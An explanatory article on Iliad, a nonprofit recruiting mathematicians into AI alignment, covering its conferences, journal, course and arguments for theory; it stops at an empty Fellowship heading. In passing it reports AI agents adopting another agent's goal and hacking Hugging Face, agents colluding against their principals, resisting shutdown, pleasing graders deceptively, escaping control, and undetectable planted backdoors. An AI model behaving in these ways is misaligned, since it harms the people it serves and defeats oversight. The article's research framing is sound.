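# Iliad's theory of change for building a mathematical AI alignment field

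## What is Iliad, and how did it grow out of a conference?

Iliad is a nonprofit that recruits mathematicians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists into AI alignment and supports their research. It describes itself as an "umbrella organization for applied math for AI alignment" in *Announcing*, a 2026 notice of its autumn courses and fellowships. It grew out of a conference series called ILIAD, which first met in Berkeley, California, in the summer of 2024.

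AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. This is difficult partly because developers don't write a modern model's aims into it directly. They adjust a neural network's many numerical parameters until its outputs score well, and the behaviour that scores well may differ from what they wanted. The difference is hardest to catch on tasks that people cannot check themselves. Governments and companies now fund work on the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, hosts an alignment research fund of over £27 million whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic.

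Empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. They change how a model learns, measure whether it misleads its users, or look for the parts of the network responsible for some behaviour. Theoretical researchers try to define concepts such as an agent, a goal, or a safe generalization, and to prove results that would also hold for systems nobody has built yet. According to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, much alignment work before deep learning took off came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They wrote that far more now comes from machine-learning conferences and company laboratories, and judged this work "heavily slanted" toward near-term concerns and ideas that suit experiment. They saw good reasons for this, since capable models now exist to test ideas on, but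 thought that abstract, long-term work still lacked suitable academic journals and conferences.

Iliad is sympathetic to theory-first alignment, the view that a mathematical understanding of learning and agency should guide alignment work and that experiments should test this understanding. When Iliad and its partner looked for mentors for Iliad's first research programme, they wanted people who had already connected deep mathematics with working machine learning.

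A theory of change is an organization's account of how it expects its activities to lead to the result it wants. A charity that hands out mosquito nets has a short one. People sleep under the nets, so mosquitoes bite them less and fewer of them catch malaria. Iliad's is longer because it takes many steps to get from a gathering of mathematicians in Berkeley to a safer AI system.

### The research areas

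Four bodies of theory made up most of the programme at the first conference, and they still account for much of what Iliad gathers.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same function. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Classical statistics assumes that different settings give different functions, so its formulas for how a model learns fail for these models. Watanabe's theory replaces them using tools from algebraic geometry and statistical mechanics. When Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, recommended $1,557,000 for Timaeus, a nonprofit that works on the theory, it described the hope for alignment as a better understanding of how training data and network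 architecture determine the way a model generalizes.

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, decide and cooperate. It draws on decision theory, logic, game theory and theoretical economics.

Computational mechanics, which the physicist James Crutchfield pioneered, is a theory of the internal states that an optimal predictor of a random process needs. For example, a source might repeatedly emit a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip. An optimal predictor of this source needs to track only its position in the three-step cycle. The theory works out these minimal states for much more complicated processes, and alignment researchers want to know whether neural networks trained on prediction learn to represent them.

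Work on causal incentives uses causal models, or diagrams of what influences what, to find out what an agent has reason to bring about. If a system is rewarded for clicks, and a user's tastes affect the clicks, the system may have an incentive to change those tastes. The diagram shows how this incentive arises and what a designer would have to cut to remove it.

### Three conferences

The organizers of ILIAD announced the first conference for 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. They billed it as a five-day event for more than 100 researchers, though the dates cover seven days. About 120 people came, according to Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel. The name doesn't seem to be an acronym, since a reader who asked what it stood for got only joke answers in the comments.

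The organizers called the theme "ecumenical" and set the goal of finding the "True Names" of AI alignment. "True Name" is alignment researcher John Wentworth's term for a mathematical definition that captures a concept so well that it survives strong optimization. An ordinary proxy doesn't survive it. For example, a school rewarded for test scores will, under enough pressure, raise the scores without the learning. With a True Name for "learning", the school could not raise its measured result unless students learned more.

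The week had five tracks. Paul Riechers led computational mechanics, Jesse Hoogland singular learning theory, Daniel Hermann agent foundations and Tom Everitt causal incentives. Wentworth led the fifth, "How It All Fits Together", on the field's history and direction. The confirmed speakers included most of the track leads, along with Crutchfield, Daniel Murfet, Adam Shai, Lucius Bushnaq, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Fernando Rosas. Some of these people had already moved into alignment from other fields, as Iliad now wants others to do. Hoogland came from physics and went on to co-found Timaeus, according to *Jesse Hoogland*, a profile published by MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers.

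The organizers built an unconference around the tracks, with participants proposing and leading most of the sessions. Attendees could follow every track, or one or two, or none. The organizers thought this the best way to "release the latent creative energies in everyone attending", and they reassured anyone daunted by this freedom that there would also be plenty of organized sessions. The format arguably suits a field whose specialists have no shared syllabus. A programme committee would have to guess in advance which conversations between, say, an algebraic geometer and a decision theorist were worth an hour.

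Tickets were free in all three years, with help for travel and accommodation according to need. The organizers gave no reason in the three announcements, but a plausible one is that they wanted people from outside the field, such as doctoral students in mathematics, who have no alignment budget and no particular reason to spend their own money. Everyone still had to apply, and one of the 2024 organizers told a disappointed applicant that there were many more applications than places.

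The second conference, ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025, and ILIAD again planned for more than 100 people. This time the organizers promoted participant-led sessions without naming any track leads. They added two subjects closer to the work of the AI companies. In safety by debate, AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The organizers' list of confirmed attendees, from a home page preserved in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*, has many of the same names as 2024 and some newer ones, including Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, Richard Ngo, Andrew Critch and Emmett Shear.

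In ILIAD's *Announcing*, the organizers scheduled the third conference, AENEID, for 3 to 7 August 2026 and raised the planned attendance to between 150 and 200. No attendance count or write-up appears to be public, so the only firm attendance figure for the series is still the 120 from 2024. Iliad also scheduled a three-week course at Lighthaven starting on 10 August, the Monday after the conference closed, and about 37 people took it.

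### From a series to an organization

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel attached a journal to the first conference with the precedents of game theory and cybernetics in mind. They wrote that an initial conference followed by a journal had helped push each field forward. The first Iliad conference and its trial proceedings had no permanent organization behind them at that stage.

Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving, recommended two grants totalling $326,630 for ODYSSEY, the second conference, according to a copy of the funder's record in Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*. The record is dated March 2025 and the recipient was a different nonprofit, Epistea, probably because Iliad didn't start until May. If about 100 to 120 people attended, the grants come to roughly $3,000 per person, which largely explains how the tickets could be free. The grants were for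 the conference, so they don't show who pays Iliad's staff. Iliad does rely on donors to some extent, since in June 2026 it was looking for someone to write grant applications and keep its "funding pipeline healthy".

On an early web page, the organization called itself the Iliad Project and described itself as a scientific nonprofit for research in alignment theory that ran the conference series and other events. By June 2026, its hiring notice also listed a taught course (the Iliad Intensive), a mentored research programme (the Iliad Fellowship), a journal and a number of research organizations under incubation, and an in-house research team, alongside several conferences. Iliad was also hiring engineers to automate parts of research. Two months later, its Director of Education wrote in another hiring post that it had 15 to 20 full-time staff. The director called Iliad "a chaotic place"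 where priorities and reporting lines keep changing, and admitted that the staff had written almost every module of the first course no more than two days before teaching it.

Iliad's executive director, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, co-wrote the 2025 post on the proceedings. Around 15 people wrote the curriculum of the first course, each on their own speciality, and the Director of Education credited the network that Gietelink Oldenziel had built over the years. This is the clearest evidence of how the conferences led to an organization, though they were surely only one source of that network. David Udell has written several of Iliad's announcements, including the release of its course materials.

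Iliad's closest partner has been PIBBSS, a research organization now called Principles of Intelligence. Late in 2025 the two advertised a six-week residency at LISA, a London centre for AI safety work, for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields. In the listing, *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*, they offered stipends of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. They wanted residents to find philanthropic money afterwards and either start new research groups or support other projects. Iliad announced the Intensive and the Fellowship as, together, an "evolution" of this pilot. The partnership continued, with Principles of Intelligence advertising for a manager to plan and run the summer 2026 Iliad Fellowship.

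### The theory of change in five links

Iliad's case is spread across announcements, job advertisements and posts by its staff. The steps below are reconstructed from these sources. People at Iliad state some steps outright, and the rest are inferred from what they do.

1. Alignment needs mathematical theory. Iliad asserts this, at least in outline. The first conference was to build "strong scientific foundations for AI alignment", and foundational research is the organization's declared purpose.

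2. Too few people can do such work. This is mostly an inference. Iliad selects applicants by "estimated mathematical strength" and pays for outreach to find theoretical talent, which would make little sense if suitable people were plentiful. Interest, on the other hand, is not scarce. The first conference had to turn people away, and applications to the Intensive rose tenfold per cohort between April and September 2026. If there is a shortage, it must be of people with the right training, or of places for them to work.

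3. An organization can recruit such people and connect them with one another. Iliad asserts this most plainly of all. Its June 2026 notice included a post for someone to build relationships with researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science and "funnel talent into Iliad's programs". The conferences are the oldest part of the same effort.

4. Their work produces results that others can use. Iliad's people state the hope and leave most of the mechanism to the reader. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel wanted to speed up "impactful research", and the residency aimed at new research groups. A new group is some way short of a usable result, so the last step here is inferred.

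5. The results reach the builders of advanced AI in time. Iliad's staff are explicit about the clock. "Timelines are short", Gietelink Oldenziel wrote in 2026, meaning that very capable AI may be only a few years off, and he concluded that the sooner people join the field, the better. The Director of Education gave the AI companies' own plans as the reason for Iliad's urgency. The route from a theorem to a company's training run is another matter. Neither of them describes one, and a reader has to suppose that researchers inside the companies will pick the work up, or that Iliad's alumni will carry it there.

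## Why does Iliad hold that alignment needs mathematical theory?

Iliad gives its reasons mostly in its teaching materials. In *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026), Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released the notes and exercises from Iliad's month-long course and explained what each module was for. Two arguments for theory come from these explanations, and another comes from the 2024 conference, whose organizers wanted to find the "True Names" of alignment. Each argument is only a sentence or two long, so readers have to supply some of the premises.

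### Agents that do not exist yet

The course introduces agent foundations with the problem that people must reason about superintelligent agents "before such systems exist and before we can learn from mistakes". The argument is roughly that experimenters can only study systems that exist, and the first serious mistake with a superintelligent agent might be impossible to undo. On this view, some facts hold for every capable agent however it is built, and mathematicians can work these out in advance, so part of what people need to know about superintelligent agents has to come from mathematics.

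Experimenters have more evidence than they did a few years ago, because weaker AI agents now exist. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that aims to recruit mathematicians, describes a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the site, which they got from another AI agent rather than a person. Investigators could learn from the attack afterwards, partly because the agents had written their reasoning in readable text. A superintelligent agent might leave no such record, and might leave nobody able to read one. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

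Mathematicians can sometimes establish facts about agents in advance, as one result that Levine recounts shows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this result, the players are programs that can read each other's code. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem stuck, because each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

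Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves the deadlock. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, then the system can prove the sentence. Here the sentence is "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of it exists, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the sentence true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the sentence, and the two programs cooperate. This matters for safety because AI agents that can read one another's code might also collude against the people they work for. The original theorem puts no limit on the length of the proofs FairBot searches. Andrew Critch later proved a version with a limit, but how high the limit must be is still an open problem.

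A more ambitious claim in the course has run into problems. Coherence arguments are meant to show that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximizes a utility function, which assigns a score to every outcome. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A trader can charge it a small fee for each swap and lead it back to where it started, with less money. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a classic statement of the argument, someone with circular preferences wastes time on taxi rides between cities. Yudkowsky noted that consistency only rules out such circles and doesn't determine which city anyone should prefer.

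According to the course materials, any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had consistent preferences that a utility function can represent. This would be very useful to know in advance, because many theorists expect such agents to gather resources and resist being shut down. A commenter on the release disputed the course's claim and was surprised that the materials didn't mention an earlier post arguing against it. The post was almost certainly *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who writes as EJT.

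Thornley objects that the theorems behind the argument assume completeness, meaning that an agent given any two options either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference without being indifferent, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would settle the choice, but it may well not.

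An agent with such gaps can protect itself from exploitation by never choosing an option that it ranks below one it has already turned down. Without this policy, it might swap the egg and a dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. An agent that follows the policy refuses the second swap, because it ranks the egg alone below the egg and the dollar it gave up. Thornley argues that the policy never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences contain no circles or similar breaks and that it can foresee the trades. The agent is then safe from these traps without maximizing any utility function. The complete class theorem, which the same module teaches, also assumes completeness.

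One reader replied that people find coherence arguments convincing for a more direct reason. Many tasks people want done, such as making a profit, already imply a ranking of all the outcomes, so an agent that does them well may have complete preferences anyway. A critic of the 2023 post thought it defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. Neither reply proves the sentence in the course. The point also matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use incomplete preferences to design agents that people can shut down. An agent with no preference between early and late shutdown has no reason to give anything up to get either.

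For Iliad this is mixed evidence. By Thornley's account, theorists repeated a false claim about future agents for more than a decade, with no experiment to correct them. But it took a theorist to find the error, and the correction suggested a design. The episode should lower confidence in the claim, made in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, that a few decades of ordinary life, plus intensive discussion with other researchers, give a theorist enough real-world information about agents. Researchers also disagree about how much foundational work remains. *We are confused about agency*, an essay named after a favourite phrase of the field, gives odds of about 65% that the phrase is wrong because researchers already have the right concepts to begin with. If so, the argument from agents that don't exist yet still holds, but it shows a need for less new mathematics.

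### Networks that work for unknown reasons

In the course's modules on learning, Lang and colleagues think it increasingly likely that the first AI systems with human-level general ability will use deep learning, the training of large neural networks. They also write that nobody has a satisfying theory of why deep learning works at all. Testers can see how a network behaves in the situations they try, but to infer how it will behave in a new one, they need some idea of why it behaved well in the others. Without a theory of learning, then, safe behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safe behaviour elsewhere.

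Researchers do not fully understand why large neural networks work on new data. These networks have enough parameters to memorize their training data, and classical statistics suggests that such models should do badly on anything new, but they mostly do well. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, a six-week programme in late 2025, started from the same gap in understanding, which makes the risks of AI difficult to assess.

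Doctors recommended aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Its good record with earlier patients was strong evidence because new patients mostly resembled them. A good record in tests is weaker evidence for an AI system, because the worry is about situations unlike the tests. Some of these are hard to stage at all, such as one in which a system has a real chance to escape human control.

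### An example from singular learning theory

Singular learning theory shows what a partial explanation might look like. A network's loss measures how badly it fits its training data, and many different solutions can have low loss. The theory compares these solutions by their local learning coefficient, λ.

A solution's λ describes how V(ε), the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, shrinks as ε gets smaller. In simple cases, V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. If λ is small, the volume shrinks slowly, and many nearby settings do nearly as well. Such a solution is simple in the theory's sense because its parameters don't have to be specified very precisely.

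For example, with a single parameter w, the loss w² is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2). The volume here is a length, 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. For the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. When ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the length shrinks tenfold for w², from 0.2 to 0.02, but only about threefold for w⁴, from 0.63 to 0.2.

A Bayesian learner doesn't settle on one parameter setting. It spreads probability over all of them and moves it toward those that fit the data. How much probability each region gets depends on its free energy, for which Watanabe found a formula. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. With the smaller terms left out, the free energy after n training examples is

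F ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the average loss per example at the region's best setting. A region's probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy gets the most.

Now suppose that the simpler solution, with λ = 1/4, fits slightly worse than the other, so its loss is higher by 0.001. At 1,000 examples, the worse fit raises its free energy by 1,000 × 0.001 = 1.0, while its smaller λ lowers it by (1/2 − 1/4) × ln 1,000, or about 1.73. The simpler solution is therefore about twice as probable as the other. At 10,000 examples, the worse fit adds 10 and the smaller λ subtracts only 2.30, so the more accurate solution is over 2,000 times as probable. The two are equally probable at around 1,900 examples. The missing terms nearly cancel for these two losses, but in a real network they could change which solution is more probable when the difference is as small as it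 is at 1,000 examples.

A Bayesian learner can therefore keep a simple, slightly wrong solution for a while, then switch to a more complex one as data accumulates. Anyone who tested the model before the switch would have learned little about the model after it.

The formula also applies when two solutions have exactly the same loss. More data never separates them by fit, but it increasingly favours the simpler one, which has the smaller λ. *Patterning* (2026) uses λ to determine which of several equally good algorithms the learner will favour. An assistant whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to please its graders might have the same loss throughout training and act differently afterwards. In principle, researchers could use the theory to work out which of them training favours, but the theory does not guarantee that the simpler one is the one people want.

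Developers, however, train large networks by stochastic gradient descent, because Bayesian inference would require weighing every possible parameter setting, which no computer can do at that scale. Gradient descent starts from one random setting and repeatedly nudges it in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of data. A region's volume matters in Bayesian inference because all regions are weighed at once. Gradient descent follows a single path, and it may end in a narrow valley because it never came near a wide one. Even n has no exact counterpart, since a developer can run many more training steps over the same examples without adding data.

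Researchers have partly linked the theory of Bayesian learning to gradient descent. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) studies a version of gradient descent with added noise. Among parameter settings that already fit perfectly, the noise draws the parameters toward regions where more directions leave the loss unchanged, and the pull grows very strong close to those regions. This resembles the Bayesian preference for simple solutions. The link is still a conjecture for ordinary training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) describes the theory as verified for Bayesian learning in small models and "conjecturally related" to the stages that researchers see when they train transformers, the type of network behind language models. Levine also considers whether the theory predicts the solutions that gradient descent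 finds an open question.

Even a complete bridge would leave some of the safety problem unsolved. The theory's main result on generalization applies to new data from the same source as the training data, whereas the course's argument is about new settings. Knowing λ may help someone tell which solution a network has learned, but they would still have to find out what that solution does in situations the training data didn't cover.

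### The limits of worst-case proofs

Another route would be to prove that a particular network behaves well, but the summary of the course's module on this is discouraging. Any explanation of a network that a person can follow leaves out detail, so a proof based on it has to bound the effect of everything omitted. The bound has to cover the worst case, in which all the omitted effects push the same way. If an explanation ignores 100 contributions of up to 0.01 each, the proof has to allow for a total error of 1, although contributions with random signs would typically add up to 0.1 or less. Over many layers, these allowances can grow until the bound is vacuous, such as a guarantee that a model gets at least 0% of its answers right.

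Lang and colleagues report that this happens even with simple models. They conclude that neither worst-case nor average-case analysis is enough alone, and point to the Alignment Research Center's work on heuristic arguments, which seeks well-reasoned estimates of a network's behaviour instead of proofs. ARIA, which runs the British government research programme *Mathematics for Safe AI*, is more hopeful about proof, but would combine proofs with scientific models of the world in which an AI acts.

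The course also teaches results about the limits of inspection. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to plant a hidden trigger in a neural network. Under a cryptographic assumption, no feasible test can detect the trigger, even if the tester can see all the network's parameters. The result supports the argument that passing tests is not enough, but it equally weakens the case for replacing tests with inspection of the network's internals.

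### True Names

*Why Agent Foundations?* (Wentworth, 2022) explains the reason for seeking True Names. When people train an AI to do more of the actions they label good, they can only label what looks good to them. The labels are therefore a proxy for what they want, and can fail in the same way as a school's test scores. Wentworth calls this failure Goodhart's law and illustrates it with a Soviet factory that made tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded the number of nails, and lumps of steel when they rewarded total weight. A powerful AI would optimize far harder than a factory manager. If every loose proxy fails under that much optimization, alignment needs definitions that still hold under it.

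Many people suspect that no such definition exists, and Wentworth offers mutual information as a counterexample. In his example, engineers worry that a secure device's radio emissions will reveal its internal signals, so they design it to make the correlation between the two zero. But correlation only measures straight-line relationships, and a clever adversary recovers the signals from subtler statistics. For example, suppose the internal signal X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the device emits X². The correlation is exactly zero, yet anyone who receives a 0 knows that X is 0.

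Mutual information closes this gap. It is the sum, over all pairs of values, of p(x,y) log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], and it is zero only when the two signals are statistically independent. In the small case it is about 0.92 bits, so it reveals the leak. If it is zero, no adversary, however ingenious, can extract information about the signals from the emissions. Wentworth wants definitions this robust for concepts such as goals, optimization and human values.

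One commenter on the post pointed out that engineers can never confirm zero mutual information from a finite number of measurements, and that a physical device will never reach exactly zero. Wentworth replied that a good approximation is enough if it holds everywhere. If a proxy is always within δ of the true value, the option that scores best on the proxy is at most 2δ worse than the truly best option, because the proxy overstates the value of the first by at most δ and understates the value of the second by at most δ. Goodhart's law is a problem when a proxy is accurate in familiar cases but badly wrong in others.

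This answers the point about exactness, but "everywhere" is a demanding condition. Another commenter noted that the engineers might also overlook a channel, such as the device's vibrations, in which case a perfect definition applied to the radio signal would not protect them.

Wentworth concedes that people sometimes manage without True Names. Markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before economists had robust mathematics for either, and the one-time pad, a method of encryption, was obviously secure before anyone could prove it. He answers that people also got markets and encryption badly wrong, many times, and that with AI they might not discover the mistake until too late. That is a good reason to look for True Names, but it doesn't show that alignment's central concepts have them. Wentworth mentions the True Name of human values only "insofar as such a thing exists". He thinks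 the acid test is to show, by both proof and experiment, that systems which fit the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept.

The organizers of ILIAD adopted the goal in 2024, before Iliad existed as an organization, so the course is better evidence of Iliad's present views. The course does continue the search, with a module on natural latents, which are hidden quantities that meet two conditions. The bias of a bent coin is an example. Once someone knows the bias, earlier tosses don't help them predict later ones. And anyone can estimate the bias from any large share of the tosses. Theorists have proved that under suitable conditions different agents' latents must agree or translate into one another. The hope is that the concepts in which people express their values are natural latents, so that an AI would have them too.

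### Others who make the case

Two institutes outside Iliad make similar arguments. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) in Cambridge, Massachusetts, draws on the history of cryptography. Early code designers patched their codes whenever somebody broke them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and invented methods that met the definition under explicit assumptions. RESI wants the same change for superintelligence, because testing can find failures but "cannot establish that important classes of problems are absent". Goldwasser founded RESI with the cryptographer Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it.

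The analogy with cryptography is encouraging about the method, but alignment's subject matter is less well defined. No one can yet specify what an AI must not do as exactly as a cryptographer can specify what an attacker must not learn, so RESI counts definitions of safety among the results it hopes to produce. It also expects impossibility results and intends to test its more promising designs in real systems.

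Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist who won the Fields Medal in July 2026, announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September. In the abstract of his talk *AI Safety and Mathematics*, he argued that designing a superintelligent system that acts safely would remain extremely complicated even if people got security and policy right. In Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, he said that the field doesn't yet have the right ideas, and that this is "where mathematicians are extremely comfortable". He wants to know how to extract what a network has learned from the numbers inside it, which is close to the course's argument about deep learning.

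The institute plans to bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, according to *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026). Its first full research semester begins in January 2027. Its initial $10 million in funding comes from Coefficient Giving, which also recommended the grants for Iliad's second conference.

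## How does Iliad recruit, train and connect researchers?

Iliad mostly recruits people earlier in their careers than the established professors with whom Tsimerman's institute will begin. The first thing Iliad added to its conferences was a place to publish.

### The Proceedings

Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel started the *Proceedings of ILIAD* to bridge what they saw as a gulf between academia and the Alignment Forum. By their account, some academics think alignment researchers do sloppy work, reinventing known results and not engaging with their strongest critics. Some alignment researchers find academia slow, incremental and too focused on credentials. The two organizers thought many of these complaints were substantially true. They wanted to combine the quick comments a forum post gets from whoever is interested with the careful reading a journal submission gets, perhaps from someone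 new to the problem.

The first issue contained nine workshop papers and came out more than eight months after the 2024 conference. The organizers called the delay "silly" and thought it should be two months at most. They had asked everyone who submitted a paper to review two others, chosen at random, so people often judged work outside their expertise. It was also hard to hold all the papers to one standard. The organizers had worried most about getting too few submissions, but they received enough, and the overall quality was good.

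For the second issue, tied to the 2025 conference, they planned to post submissions publicly so that anyone could volunteer a review. They offered about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. One reviewer of each accepted paper would earn another $100 for writing a "reviewer abstract", printed beside the authors' own, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers may spend days understanding a paper, but most journals publish only the fact that it was accepted.

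The team behind the Alignment Journal, the permanent journal that followed, released three of these abstracts in April 2026. One is for a paper on very wide neural networks with random parameters. The Alignment Research Center has conjectured, roughly, that when a network has a property far too unlikely to be a coincidence, the property has a short explanation. To make this precise, theorists need a baseline of networks that behave like random functions. The paper proves that wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when their activation function, which each neuron applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs.

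The popular activation function ReLU, max(0, z), fails this test because its average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. If the signals from two inputs are uncorrelated at one layer, ReLU gives them a correlation of 1/π, about 0.32, at the next. Subtracting 0.40 from the function removes this correlation. The anonymous reviewer called the result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", an assessment a newcomer could not have learned from the authors' abstract.

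Daniel Herrmann, who led a track at the first conference, reviewed a paper on decision theory. Herrmann warned readers that its theorems rest on strong assumptions and that anyone hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". The warning is more candid than most published abstracts, and the team reported very little conflict with authors over the wording.

Reviewing cost about $850 per paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at $300 each plus $100 for the abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer the authors afterwards. The promised payment may have helped with the first reports, but the team acknowledged that the conference deadline may have helped too. About eight months after the conference, the team had not paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme.

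### The Alignment Journal

The Proceedings let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, but the new journal will not, because its version is meant to be the permanent one that others cite. Academics need such publications to advance their careers, so the change matters for attracting them to the journal.

The Alignment Journal's editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". These can be theorems or conceptual arguments precise enough to be shown wrong. The editors also welcome experiments that test such claims. They ask for refutations and for attempts at formalization that failed for a clear reason, since these could save a newcomer from spending months on an approach that doesn't work.

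The team plans to pay reviewers more this time. Under one proposed scale, a review would earn $100 plus $20 per page, doubled if it is excellent. Reviewers would earn another $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline, and $300 for the reviewer abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, sent a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, sent two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500. The team thinks an average of $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000. But some of the reviewers the team might most want cannot accept payment, including staff at the UK AI Security Institute and many foreign graduate students.

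Eight senior editors decide what the journal accepts. They include Vanessa Kosoy and Daniel Murfet, who were confirmed speakers for the first ILIAD conference, and established academics in neighbouring fields, such as Andrew Saxe of University College London and Benjamin Van Roy of Stanford. Tsimerman and Alignment Research Center founder Paul Christiano are advisers. This mix of editors and advisers is the best evidence so far that the project can bring the two communities together.

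Iliad provides only operational support for the journal. Principles of Intelligence is the journal's legal sponsor, and the journal's announcement describes Iliad as another Principles of Intelligence project. The journal expects to become an independent nonprofit. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, is paying for the journal's first year.

The Alignment Journal has been slower to start than its founders hoped. When they announced it, they expected submissions in April 2026 at the earliest and hoped eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. By late summer they were only starting to invite selected authors, with open submissions planned for October. They admitted that the project could fail and promised to publish data on turnaround times, reviewer workload and author satisfaction.

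One reader warned the founders that phrases in their announcement, such as "credibly status-accruing", would make ordinary academics feel that the announcement wasn't addressed to them. The founders replied that this was just how they tended to talk.

### The Intensive

Iliad's first training programme was a six-week residency in late 2025 for researchers with a doctorate or equivalent experience. Each was to work with a mentor on a research proposal, and according to *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* they could take part remotely and keep their academic posts. Iliad doesn't appear to have published the proposals or said which were funded. Dan MacKinlay, one of the journal's two managing editors, was a PIBBSS research resident at the same London centre and may have taken part in this residency.

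Iliad then separated teaching from research. The Intensive usually lasts four weeks, and its students typically have a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Iliad said the first one ran from 10am to 6pm, five days a week, with a different module each day. The 20 modules covered alignment, learning, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a neural network), agency and safety guarantees. Students got $5,000 toward travel and housing, plus lunch and dinner on weekdays. Iliad compares the course to ARENA, which trains people in the engineering side of alignment research, but says the Intensive has more mathematics and less coding.

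The day on debate illustrates the level of the material. Suppose an AI reports the result of a calculation with a million steps, and a second AI disputes it. A judge who can't follow the whole calculation asks both AIs what the result was halfway through. If they disagree there, the error is in the first half; otherwise, it is in the second. The judge repeats this process on the half that contains the error, and after about 20 questions only one step is left, which the judge can check.

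Students prove that an idealized debate of this sort can settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take impractically long. They then study how debate can fail, such as when a dishonest debater builds an argument with so many parts that neither side can find the flawed one.

Iliad says it selects on mathematical strength, but its requirements were modest at first. Forty people applied for the 16 places in April 2026. Someone who had taken courses in calculus and probability, and had self-studied linear algebra and real analysis, asked if that was enough. Iliad answered that it probably would have been for the April cohort.

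Admission has probably become more competitive since April. The tenfold rise in applicants per cohort implies around 400 applicants for September. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists autumn cohorts of around 35, so Iliad might have accepted about one applicant in eleven, compared with two in five in April. However, the number of different people applying could be much smaller than the totals suggest, because a single form covers several programmes and the same person may apply to every cohort. Iliad's Director of Education attributed most of the interest to the course's novelty and uniqueness and to Iliad's outreach.

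Participants gave the first course, held in April, mixed reviews. Iliad (2026) reported that they broadly liked it, recommended it to others and thought similar courses were hard to find. One called it "life changing". But the quality of teaching was uneven, and some participants weren't convinced by the choice of topics. The order of the modules had often depended on when particular staff were free. Most of these problems are fixable, and Iliad has been hiring teachers and writers to fix them. The testimonials are less informative, since Iliad chose which ones to print and people who have just spent an intense month together may not be the best judges of its value.

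About 68 people had taken the course by the end of August, in cohorts of about 16, 15 and 37. Three more cohorts of 35, in September, October and November, would bring the total to around 170. For 2027, the Director of Education hopes to run cohorts in both London and the Bay Area every month, if Iliad has enough money and applicants. With 24 cohorts of 35, Iliad would teach 840 people a year, and travel and housing allowances alone would cost $4.2 million. Iliad also plans an advanced course, an online version and local versions at universities.

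### The Fellowship

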